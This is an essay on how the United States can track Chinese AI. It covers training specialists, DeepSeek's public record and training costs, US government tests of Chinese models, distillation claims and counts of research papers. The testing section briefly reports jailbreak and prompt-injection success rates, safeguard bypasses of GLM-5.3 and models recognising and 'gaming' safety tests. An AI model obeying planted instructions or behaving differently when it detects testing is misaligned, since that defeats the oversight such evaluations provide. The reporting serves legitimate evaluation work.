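USCET's report is the fullest recent account of these problems. Its eight-member working group, chaired by the China scholar David Lampton, included a former senior CIA analyst, Dennis Wilder, and a former State Department official, Mark Lambert. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the group consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, and most members visited Beijing. The group spoke to the FBI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, and Chinese officials.

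The group made eight recommendations:

1. Senior American officials should say publicly that the country needs people who have studied in China.
2. Americans should press Chinese officials and universities to make research easier for visiting scholars.
3. Government agencies should explain how time in China affects a security clearance, and make it clear that studying there does not disqualify anyone.
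4. Universities and officials should agree on guidance for travellers, covering surveillance, data security and approaches by intelligence agents.
5. Research security rules should allow more freedom in the social sciences and humanities than in science and engineering.
6. Policymakers should support the American academic centres that still operate in China.
7. The two governments should hold regular talks about education.
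8. Washington should restore its suspended funding and create a new fellowship for serious scholars in China.

The third proposal would cost little and could work quickly. Agencies could publish typical waiting times and list the kinds of contact that cause concern, such as taking money from the Chinese government. The eighth proposal matters most for training experts, partly because many students are unwilling to accept Chinese funding as an alternative.

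The study's main weakness is that it relies on consultations and includes little quantitative data. It doesn't show how many applicants with experience of China were refused a clearance or gave up waiting for one, or how many specialists are about to retire, so its forecast of a critical shortage is an informed guess. More than half the organisations it consulted were universities or academic centres, which have an interest in more funding and easier travel. The US embassy in Beijing paid for the work. But Wilder's career and the FBI's involvement make it harder to dismiss the conclusions as professors arguing for their own interests.

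The study also covers only the social sciences and humanities. The group consulted Mars, Visa and Johnson & Johnson, but no AI developer. The study's fifth recommendation would keep stricter rules for technical subjects, which is reasonable because both governments want to protect that research. But it would not help an American machine-learning student who wanted to spend a year at Tsinghua University, while a historian would find it much easier to go.

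### Taiwan, native speakers and engineers

Taiwan is the obvious alternative to the mainland for learning Mandarin, and the number of Americans studying there reached a record in 2024–25, according to IIE. It is safe, its language schools are excellent, and students who go there avoid the questions that a year in Beijing can raise in a security review. Taiwan uses traditional characters, but a good student can adjust to the mainland's simplified ones in a few months. Technical vocabulary also differs. For example, "artificial intelligence" is *rengong zhineng* on the mainland and *rengong zhihui* in Taiwan.

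Students in Taiwan can't learn how the mainland's institutions work in practice. The director of Taiwan's Fulbright programme, who once taught on the mainland, told Camp he feared that the United States was losing a generation with the language and personal skills it needed, even though applications to Taiwan were rising. Training in Taiwan is good enough for someone who will mostly read documents in Washington, but it is only a good start for someone who has to judge whether a local government will carry out an order from Beijing.

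The United States also has about 3.5 million residents who speak Chinese at home, though some speak Cantonese and many who grew up in America read Chinese poorly. Chinese-born researchers are especially important in AI. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Many of them know people at Chinese labs and can read a technical interview as easily in Chinese as in English.

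The American government has difficulty using the knowledge of Chinese-born experts. A security clearance normally requires American citizenship, and having relatives in China can delay or block it because the Chinese authorities might put pressure on those relatives. That danger is real, but American universities lost a good deal by distrusting Soviet émigrés after the war. Much of the work on Chinese AI uses public material, so a research centre outside the intelligence agencies could employ Chinese-born staff without giving them access to secrets. The centre should also protect these staff from being asked to inform on friends, or few will apply.

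Engineers could also learn to read Chinese. ALPAC cited 200 hours for learning to read Russian papers, and the Foreign Service Institute allows twice as long for Chinese as for Russian, which suggests about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time study. That is probably optimistic, because a beginner can learn the Russian alphabet in a few days but needs a couple of thousand characters to read Chinese comfortably. Language models can now translate most technical papers, but a shorter course might still be worthwhile if it taught engineers to recognise important terms and check them against a translation.

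### People who know both AI and Chinese

Understanding some Chinese terms requires knowledge of both the language and AI. In AI research, *duiqi* means "alignment", the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. In Chinese technology companies it is also office slang for making sure that colleagues agree. A job advertisement that asks for experience of *duiqi* might therefore refer to AI safety work or to getting colleagues to agree. A translator who knows no AI could miss the technical meaning, while the slang could be unfamiliar to an engineer who learned Chinese from textbooks.

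Most of this work does not need people trained in both the language and the technology. Pairs with one specialist in each, like Holland and Ware at RAND, are cheaper and quicker to set up. But each partner has to notice when to ask the other, and someone who knows both fields is more likely to spot a problem that neither specialist would raise. A sensible service would consist mostly of pairs, with a smaller group of people trained in both fields working among them.

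People in that smaller group could start as either computer scientists or China specialists. A computer scientist would need about two years of full-time Chinese, preferably one of them in Taiwan or on the mainland, and a year studying Chinese politics and industry. A China specialist who is good at mathematics would need a two-year technical master's degree and a year working at an AI developer or testing organisation. Either route takes about three years after a first degree.

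The illustrative numbers below give an idea of the scale. Suppose the United States wanted 100 doubly trained people in permanent posts, some in government and some in outside research groups. That is about six for each of the eight leading Chinese developers and nine main state bodies, although many would work on chips or research papers instead.

| | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements | People stay for ten years on average | 10 a year |
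| Training places | Half the trainees drop out or take other jobs | 20 a year |
| People in training | The course lasts three years | 60 at a time |
| Cost of training | $100,000 per trainee per year | $6 million a year |
| Cost of posts | $250,000 each, including overheads | $25 million a year |

The $31 million annual total is well under half of what the 2024 bill would have spent on a public translation centre. Most of the money would fund jobs rather than teaching. If agencies paid for the training but not the posts, they would save less than they expected, because many graduates would join AI companies, which can pay far more than ordinary federal salary scales, whose maximum is below $200,000. Fixed terms of two or three years might attract people who did not want to leave the industry for good, and would keep their technical knowledge current.

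A course that began in autumn 2027 would produce its first graduates in 2030. At ten a year, it would supply only 70 people by 2036, even if none left. The first posts would therefore have to go to Chinese-born researchers and to the few Americans who already have both skills.

Agencies would also have to create the posts and start security checks before students finished their courses. Otherwise graduates could be left waiting for federal jobs, as happened in the mid-2000s to many students in the Pentagon programme that sponsors the Boren Awards.

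## Following Chinese AI labs: the DeepSeek case

DeepSeek shows how much an outsider with the right skills can learn about a Chinese lab, because almost everything that startled Americans about the company in January 2025 was already public. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Hangzhou hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money and chips. Over the next 18 months, he gave two long interviews and his staff published a series of models and papers.

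| Date | What became public | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang's first long interview, in Chinese, with the business outlet 36Kr, which listed High-Flyer among the few Chinese companies with over 10,000 graphics chips | Chinese technology readers |
| November 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, the company's first open-weight model | Programmers who used open models |
| February 2024 | A paper in English on mathematical reasoning, with the training method later used for R1 | Machine-learning researchers |
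| May 2024 | The V2 model, at about $0.14 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input | Chinese rivals, which cut their own prices; the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis |
| July 2024 | Liang's second interview with 36Kr | Chinese readers; ChinaTalk published a translation on 27 November |
| 20 November 2024 | A preview of R1, which DeepSeek said matched OpenAI's o1-preview on hard mathematics | American AI researchers |
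| 26 December 2024 | The V3 model, with a technical report that gave its training cost | Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who called it "a joke of a budget" |
| 20 January 2025 | R1, with its weights and a paper | Investors, politicians and the general public, within a week |

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting its value by almost $600 billion, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. Investors could have read about the training cost a month earlier. The main novelty was a free app that showed users the model's reasoning and had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart.

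Specialists had described the company accurately well before then. The introduction to the July 2024 interview quoted SemiAnalysis's chief analyst, who thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. But few of these specialists made a forecast with a date, and the reaction in Washington suggests that not many senior officials had read their work.

### What different readers could learn

In two Chinese-language interviews with 36Kr, Liang said that DeepSeek was short of advanced chips, not money, and that he mostly hired recent graduates of Chinese universities. He also explained why he gave his models away. English translations appeared four months after the second interview and about a year and a half after the first. A language model could have translated either one in a minute, so the delay happened because it was nobody's job to notice that a hedge fund manager in Hangzhou was worth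 reading.

The papers were in English but required knowledge of machine learning. The February 2024 paper introduced a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. Each answer's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The usual method needs a second large model to estimate how good each answer is, and training without that model saves a lot of computing. A specialist who read the paper knew the core of R1's training method 11 months before R1 was released.

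Nobody outside the company could know how much it had spent in total, how many chips it could use or how many experiments had failed. In November 2024 SemiAnalysis's chief analyst said DeepSeek had over 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The H100 is the most powerful of the original Hopper chips, and the US government had banned its sale to China in 2022. Nvidia had legally sold China two weaker versions, the H800 and the H20. So the first estimate was compatible with mostly legal purchases, while the second implied large-scale smuggling. Readers had to know something about both chips and export rules to see the difference, and neither speaker published evidence that would settle the number.

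### The $5.6 million training cost

The most famous number about DeepSeek comes from a table in the V3 report. The company said it had used 2.788 million hours of H800 time, and it assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

Spread over the 2,048 chips in the cluster, that is about 57 days of work.

An engineer could check whether the reported hours were plausible. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The main training run took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion calculations a second. That is roughly a third of an H800's maximum speed at the usual 16-bit precision, and a sixth of its maximum at the 8-bit precision that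 DeepSeek used for much of the work. Well-run clusters often reach such speeds, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 in the reported hours without a secret supply of chips.

The figure covered only the final training run. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the purchase of chips. Most people who repeated the number omitted DeepSeek's warning, much as politicians had omitted the CIA's warnings about its comparisons of Soviet and American output. Many also gave the figure as the cost of R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further. DeepSeek reported that this further training cost $294,000 in a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, published in Nature in September 2025.

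Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* was among the articles that corrected the error at the time. It cited Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI and had written in early January 2025 that a year of running DeepSeek probably cost closer to $500 million than $5.5 million. SemiAnalysis later estimated that the company and its parent fund had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Both figures are outside estimates, and the second depends on the disputed number of chips.

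The fair comparison is with the final training run of a similar American model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter export controls, but if his figure is right, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, not a hundred times cheaper. Second Thoughts also pointed out that DeepSeek had an easier job than OpenAI did with GPT-4, because the field had advanced in the meantime.

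Analysts disagree about what made the run cheap. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, think the shortage of chips probably led DeepSeek to some of its innovations, such as better use of memory. That fits what Liang told 36Kr. But American labs also had strong reasons to cut costs, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips.

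### Watching a lab from outside

Technical reports are still the best starting point. They describe a model's design in detail, because other engineers would notice a design that did not work, but they rarely say much about the training data or about failures. Their author lists are useful too. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 people named on DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had never left China to study or work. Job advertisements can show what a company wants to do next, though a vacancy is not a hire. (Counting papers across the whole country is a different exercise.)

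An open-weight model lets outsiders check a company's claims directly. They can run it on their own machines, measure what it can do and work out what it costs to operate, which helps show whether a low price is subsidized. Outsiders still can't recover the training data from the weights, and the company may have a better model it has not released.

The availability of financial records depends on who owns the lab. Zhipu, or Z.ai, has to publish accounts because it listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, but DeepSeek does not. Zhipu's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022, while its market value rose from $7 billion at listing to $65 billion by mid-July. Chip purchases are harder to follow than revenue, because companies can rent computing from others, use it abroad or buy through intermediaries. Even a correct count of chips does not show how many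 are used to train new models and how many are used to answer customers' questions.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, but downloads, though easy to count, are a poor measure of use. One company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a thousand students may download it and never open it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on China's open-weight developers (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), therefore recommends that policymakers study how people deploy these models.

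Some analysts visit the labs. Lambert toured several leading Chinese labs in the spring of 2026 and discussed their research culture, shortage of computing power and reasons for releasing open models in a podcast interview, AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*. A visitor who builds models can ask better questions than a diplomat and can tell when an answer makes no sense. But Chinese labs have good reason not to tell an American competitor how many restricted chips they own.

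### The US government's tests

The American government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. The centre is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and NIST lists assessing "adversary" systems and looking for hidden backdoors among its duties.

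| Published | Model | What the testers ran | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Behind the best American models on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test in four languages | A modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind |
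| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus tests of security and safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Hacking tests only, with the UK's AI Security Institute | Better than GLM-5.2, well behind the best American models |
| September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Hacking tests | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

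To express a lag in months, CAISI needs a single scale for models that were given different tests. It borrows a method from school examinations that gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher. If GPT-5.5 solved 90 per cent of tasks at some level of difficulty, V4 Pro would solve about 39 per cent. CAISI then looked for an older American model with a score similar to V4 Pro's and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro.

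By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matches American models that are only two months old. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests, and the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) show the same pattern.

| Benchmark (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
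| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in a new language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

The models score almost equally in mathematics and science, where all of them are close to full marks, but they are far apart on PortBench, a test that CAISI built and keeps secret. An average of mostly easy public tests will therefore show a small gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, which does not contradict a lag of several months.

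PortBench is secret, so outsiders have to trust that CAISI designed it fairly. But developers can't train on it, as they may have done with public tests, by accident or on purpose. CAISI also chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA to make sure it was running the model properly. These precautions make its estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's, though "eight months" is an average over five equally weighted fields. UK AISI, which tested only hacking, put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

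CAISI's first report was more open to criticism, mainly for how officials presented it. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests did find serious weaknesses. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents based on that model were also 12 times more likely than those based on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

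Some of those findings were soon out of date. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less. By May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The 2025 numbers cover three old models from one company, so an official can't rely on them to describe Chinese models today.

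CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so its results may not apply to Z.ai's own chatbot, which could have extra filters. It also switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards when measuring ability, to show what a model can do, but used versions with those safeguards on when measuring safety, to show what the public gets. Both choices are reasonable, but the safeguards block many hacking tasks, so no ordinary customer can use an American model that has both the hacking score and the safety score CAISI reported.

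CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and about 7 per cent in English, so a tester who asked only in English would have called the model fairly uncensored.

Speed is another constraint. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, a proposal that the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) put in its headline. CAISI took 22 days to finish its work on GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish a summary. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared after a week, but the testers had to leave a lot out. Its estimate of overall hacking ability depends on one benchmark with 41 tasks, on which K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 on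 the same benchmark, so small differences between reports may come from the test set-up.

The testers also gave K3 ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack once, but no one was defending the network, so this does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

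GLM-5.3 is the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of assessments. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its results on 17 September, and private testers then added their own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report getting past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the test. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular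 had recorded for an openly available model.

Testing may become less reliable as models get better at recognising it. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a model that recognises an ability test still has to complete the tasks.

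### Did Chinese labs copy American models?

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do it with their own models, and DeepSeek released six small models that it had distilled from R1. American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way. Within days of the market panic in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing so.

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June the software company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates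 AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

These accusations combine three claims: that a lab collected the outputs, that it trained on them, and that much of its model's ability comes from them. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next.

Similar behaviour is the weakest kind of evidence of distillation. V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, but any model trained on recent web pages will absorb some of ChatGPT's answers because the internet is full of them. Suppose a distilled model would make this mistake 60 per cent of the time and one that was not distilled would make it 40 per cent of the time. Someone who initially put the chance of distillation at 50 per cent should then raise it only to 60 per cent. Matching mistakes on obscure questions would be stronger evidence, provided the same mistakes did not appear on public websites.

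Account records are much better evidence that a lab collected outputs. Thousands of accounts that share payment methods and send similar questions about reasoning or coding are hard to explain as ordinary use. But Anthropic holds the full records, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. The records also can't show what the lab did with the answers, which it might have used for training, for testing its own model or not at all.

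Test results don't establish whether the models were distilled either. A distilled model should do well on the kinds of task its makers copied and worse on unfamiliar ones, which is the pattern CAISI found in V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But training too narrowly for public benchmarks would produce the same pattern without any copying. GLM-5.2 also scored far below both of its alleged teachers on PortBench. That rules out a perfect copy but not distillation, since distilled models usually perform worse than their teachers.

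The best evidence that R1 was original work is that other teams soon got smaller versions of its method to work on their own models. The R1 paper described an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by trial and error, without worked examples. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training. OpenAI had hidden the full reasoning of its o1 model from customers, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied that reasoning. In the Nature version of the paper, DeepSeek denied deliberately training V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. So R1's reasoning method was very probably DeepSeek's own, even if some of V3's knowledge came indirectly from American models.

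The most useful experiment on the 2026 models would be to train the same model twice, with and without the suspect data, and compare the two versions. Only the accused labs could do this with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results. An outside team could approximate it by training an open model on a similar number of Claude's answers, with Anthropic's permission, and measuring how much the model improved.

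Lambert argued in February 2026 that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference to a large model, while the millions that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could have helped. American companies take the threat more seriously, but they also have a commercial interest in people believing that their rivals' progress is borrowed. Another possible explanation is that Chinese labs learned from one another. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Lambert noted that some of them started building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many came close to the best open models within six months. DeepSeek had published its methods and weights, so other labs could copy a great deal without using fraudulent accounts.

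## Mapping Chinese AI research papers

Anyone who wanted to learn from DeepSeek's February 2024 paper first had to find it among many others. Researchers in China publish about 77,000 AI papers a year in English alone. That is too many to read, so analysts also use computers to sort and count them, a method called bibliometrics. The counts can show which subjects are growing and who works on them, but a country's share depends heavily on the counting rules.

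### How the map is made

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, publishes its method in unusual detail through its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a website with free data tools. ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database, the Merged Academic Corpus, covers each step.

The corpus holds more than 280 million articles on every subject. Software collects new records each week from five sources, including arXiv, where AI researchers usually post papers before formal publication, and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. Many records contain little information, and about half have no abstract.

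The same paper often appears on arXiv and later in a journal, so the software has to remove duplicates. It strips accents, punctuation and spaces from the text, then compares the title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). If two of the four match, it treats the records as one paper. One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also agree. The rules work less well across languages, so a team that publishes the same result in Chinese and in English may get credit twice.

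Next, the software has to identify which papers are about AI. A search for "neural network" would also catch papers on the brain. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared four methods and found that a classifier trained on arXiv papers did much better than the others. Authors choose subject tags for their own arXiv papers, and arXiv's editors correct them. CSET trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of tagged papers, then ran it on everything else published since 2010 with an English title or abstract. For Chinese text, it recommended a cruder keyword search.

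The software assigns countries based on the employers listed on a paper, not the authors' nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts towards the United States. It tries to match variants such as "Google Research" and "Google UK" to standard names, but it has no country for 28 per cent of the organisations in the corpus.

The software then counts how often other papers cite each article and ranks it against articles from the same year, because a 2019 paper has had longer to collect citations than a 2024 one. For its Map of Science, ETO also sorts papers into nearly 92,000 clusters, grouping those that cite each other unusually often and use similar words. An analyst interested in drone swarms can look up the relevant cluster and see which institutes publish in it, without knowing any names beforehand.

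### How the rules change the ranking

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose researchers in China, the United States and Europe publish 100 AI papers in English. Chinese teams write 45 of them alone and American teams write 25 alone. American and European teams write another 25 together, and Chinese and American teams write five together. Chinese teams also publish 50 papers only in Chinese.

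| Papers included | Credit for a joint paper | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | One full paper for each country | 50 | 55 | 25 |
| English only | Split between the countries | 47.5 | 40 | 12.5 |
| English and Chinese | One full paper for each country | 100 | 55 | 25 |
| English and Chinese | Split between the countries | 97.5 | 40 | 12.5 |

The United States ranks first under one set of counting rules and has less than half of China's total under another, even though the underlying papers are the same. Giving each country full credit for a jointly written paper favours countries whose researchers often collaborate with foreigners.

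ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the tool with the newest figures, sets out the rules in the first row. A joint paper counts once for each country, however many authors it has there. The Almanac leaves out articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract. Some Chinese-language articles have an English abstract, but they count only if they are in the corpus.

Leaving out Chinese-language papers can also inflate measures of quality. Suppose China publishes 50 papers in English, averaging 20 citations each, and 50 in Chinese, averaging 2. The average for all 100 is 11. Counting only the English-language papers would halve China's measured output and nearly double its citations per paper.

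Chinese policy can change which language researchers publish in. In 2020 the science ministry asked that at least a third of the papers researchers submit for evaluation come from domestic journals. Some of those journals publish in English, but if researchers move good work into Chinese, an English-only count will wrongly show a slowdown.

### What the newest counts show

China leads on volume in every recent count. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO found 459,932 English-language AI articles with an author in China and 261,681 with one in the United States. China's annual output more than doubled over the period, while America's grew by 35 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses OpenAlex and a different classifier, and covers AI papers within computer science. Like ETO, it counts only English-language papers and gives each country full credit for joint ones. The table shows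 both counts, along with ETO's *AI safety* figures and an estimate for autonomy research (self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines) from ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

| Measure | Source | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | ETO | 2019–24 | 25% | 14% |
| Most-cited tenth of AI papers | ETO | 2019–24 | 33% | 24% |
| AI papers in computer science | Stanford HAI | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
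| Citations to AI papers | Stanford HAI | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| The year's 100 most-cited AI papers | Stanford HAI | 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Autonomy papers | ETO | 2019–24 | 19% | 18% |
| AI safety papers | ETO | 2019–24 | 12% | 21% |
| Most-cited tenth of AI safety papers | ETO | 2019–24 | 16% | 30% |

China leads in highly cited work because it publishes more papers. About 13 per cent of its AI papers are in the most-cited tenth, compared with 16 per cent of American papers and 18 per cent of British ones. The United States is still slightly ahead at the very top, but its lead has shrunk since 2021, when it had 64 of the year's 100 most-cited papers and China had 33.

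The ranking is much more reliable than the exact shares. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), based on the company's own database, gave China more than 40 per cent of the world's citation attention in 2024, about twice Stanford's figure. It also found that China published as many AI papers that year as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined. Part of the gap between the two citation figures may come from missing data, because Stanford could not assign a country to 39 per cent of the year's papers. Excluding those papers would raise China's share of output from 17.8 to about 29 per cent, and America's from 7.3 to 12.

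AI researchers often publish their best work at conferences instead of in journals. The largest conference, NeurIPS, drew about 26,000 people in 2025. Stanford's index gives attendance totals but does not break them down by country. The think tank MacroPolo found that 28 per cent of researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS worked in China in 2022, up from 11 per cent in 2019, while the American share fell from 59 to 42 per cent. MacroPolo counted people, grouped by employer, rather than papers, and its figures are now four years old.

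### Counting AI safety research

AI safety is the clearest exception to China's lead. It makes up about 1.5 per cent of China's AI papers and 4.5 per cent of America's. But China's output on the subject grew by 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Tsinghua University published 588 safety papers, second to Carnegie Mellon's 646, and had more in the most-cited tenth than any other organisation.

These figures depend on what counts as safety. ETO's definition includes robustness, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment, so a paper on why a medical image classifier gave a certain answer could qualify. ETO staff labelled 2,806 papers by hand to build its safety classifier. When colleagues independently labelled 256 of them, the two sets of labels agreed only 75 per cent of the time.

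The classifier has a similar problem. In tests, 73 per cent of the papers it tagged as safety research were tagged correctly, and it found 80 per cent of the actual safety papers. If it tags 1,000 papers, then, about 730 are safety research and it has missed roughly 185 others. The two kinds of error mostly cancel out in the total, but they could still distort a comparison between countries if, for example, Chinese authors describe the same work in different terms.

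Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024), of the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, used a much narrower definition in *State of AI Safety in China*. They looked for research on risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or a tendency to seek power. They found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month over the six months to May 2024, a substantial portion of them written by 11 groups. That is about 180 papers a year, whereas ETO's total works out at more than 1,100. The smaller number is more useful for finding out whether Chinese researchers worry about losing control of AI, and the report also identifies people to talk to.

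Comparing successive editions is risky too. In April 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that 58 per cent of the most-cited safety papers had American authors and 20 per cent had Chinese authors. The newest figures are 30 and 16 per cent. ETO changed its data sources and its software for identifying organisations in October 2025, which probably explains more of the drop in the American share than any decline in American research does.

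### What appears only in Chinese

These counts exclude much useful material. A Chinese doctoral thesis often describes equipment and failed experiments that a short conference paper leaves out. Many patents exist only in Chinese, and Stanford HAI credits China with 74 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. However, between 2010 and 2024, American patents received 52 per cent of the citations from later AI patents and Chinese patents received 30 per cent, although inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country.

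Domestic journals carry debates that Chinese authors have little reason to publish in English. CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare, in which Chinese defence experts complained of technical problems that could keep the armed forces from getting the full benefit of AI. As with complaints in the Soviet press, some of these may have been bids for a bigger budget.

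Procurement notices, in which a government body announces what it wants to buy or has bought, are more concrete. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They wanted to know whether the PLA was buying from civilian companies, as Beijing has long urged it to.

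The researchers first searched for Chinese keywords, then used a second keyword list and, separately, an OpenAI model to classify each contract as AI-related or not. Where the two results differed, a person decided. The notices listed 1,560 winners. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, the researchers looked up the 338 that had won at least twice.

Nearly three-quarters of these repeat winners were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and as a group they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But 11 of the top 15 suppliers were state companies or research institutions with defence ties. Most of the companies that did not call themselves state-owned were not under American sanctions, so a list of well-known defence firms would miss them.

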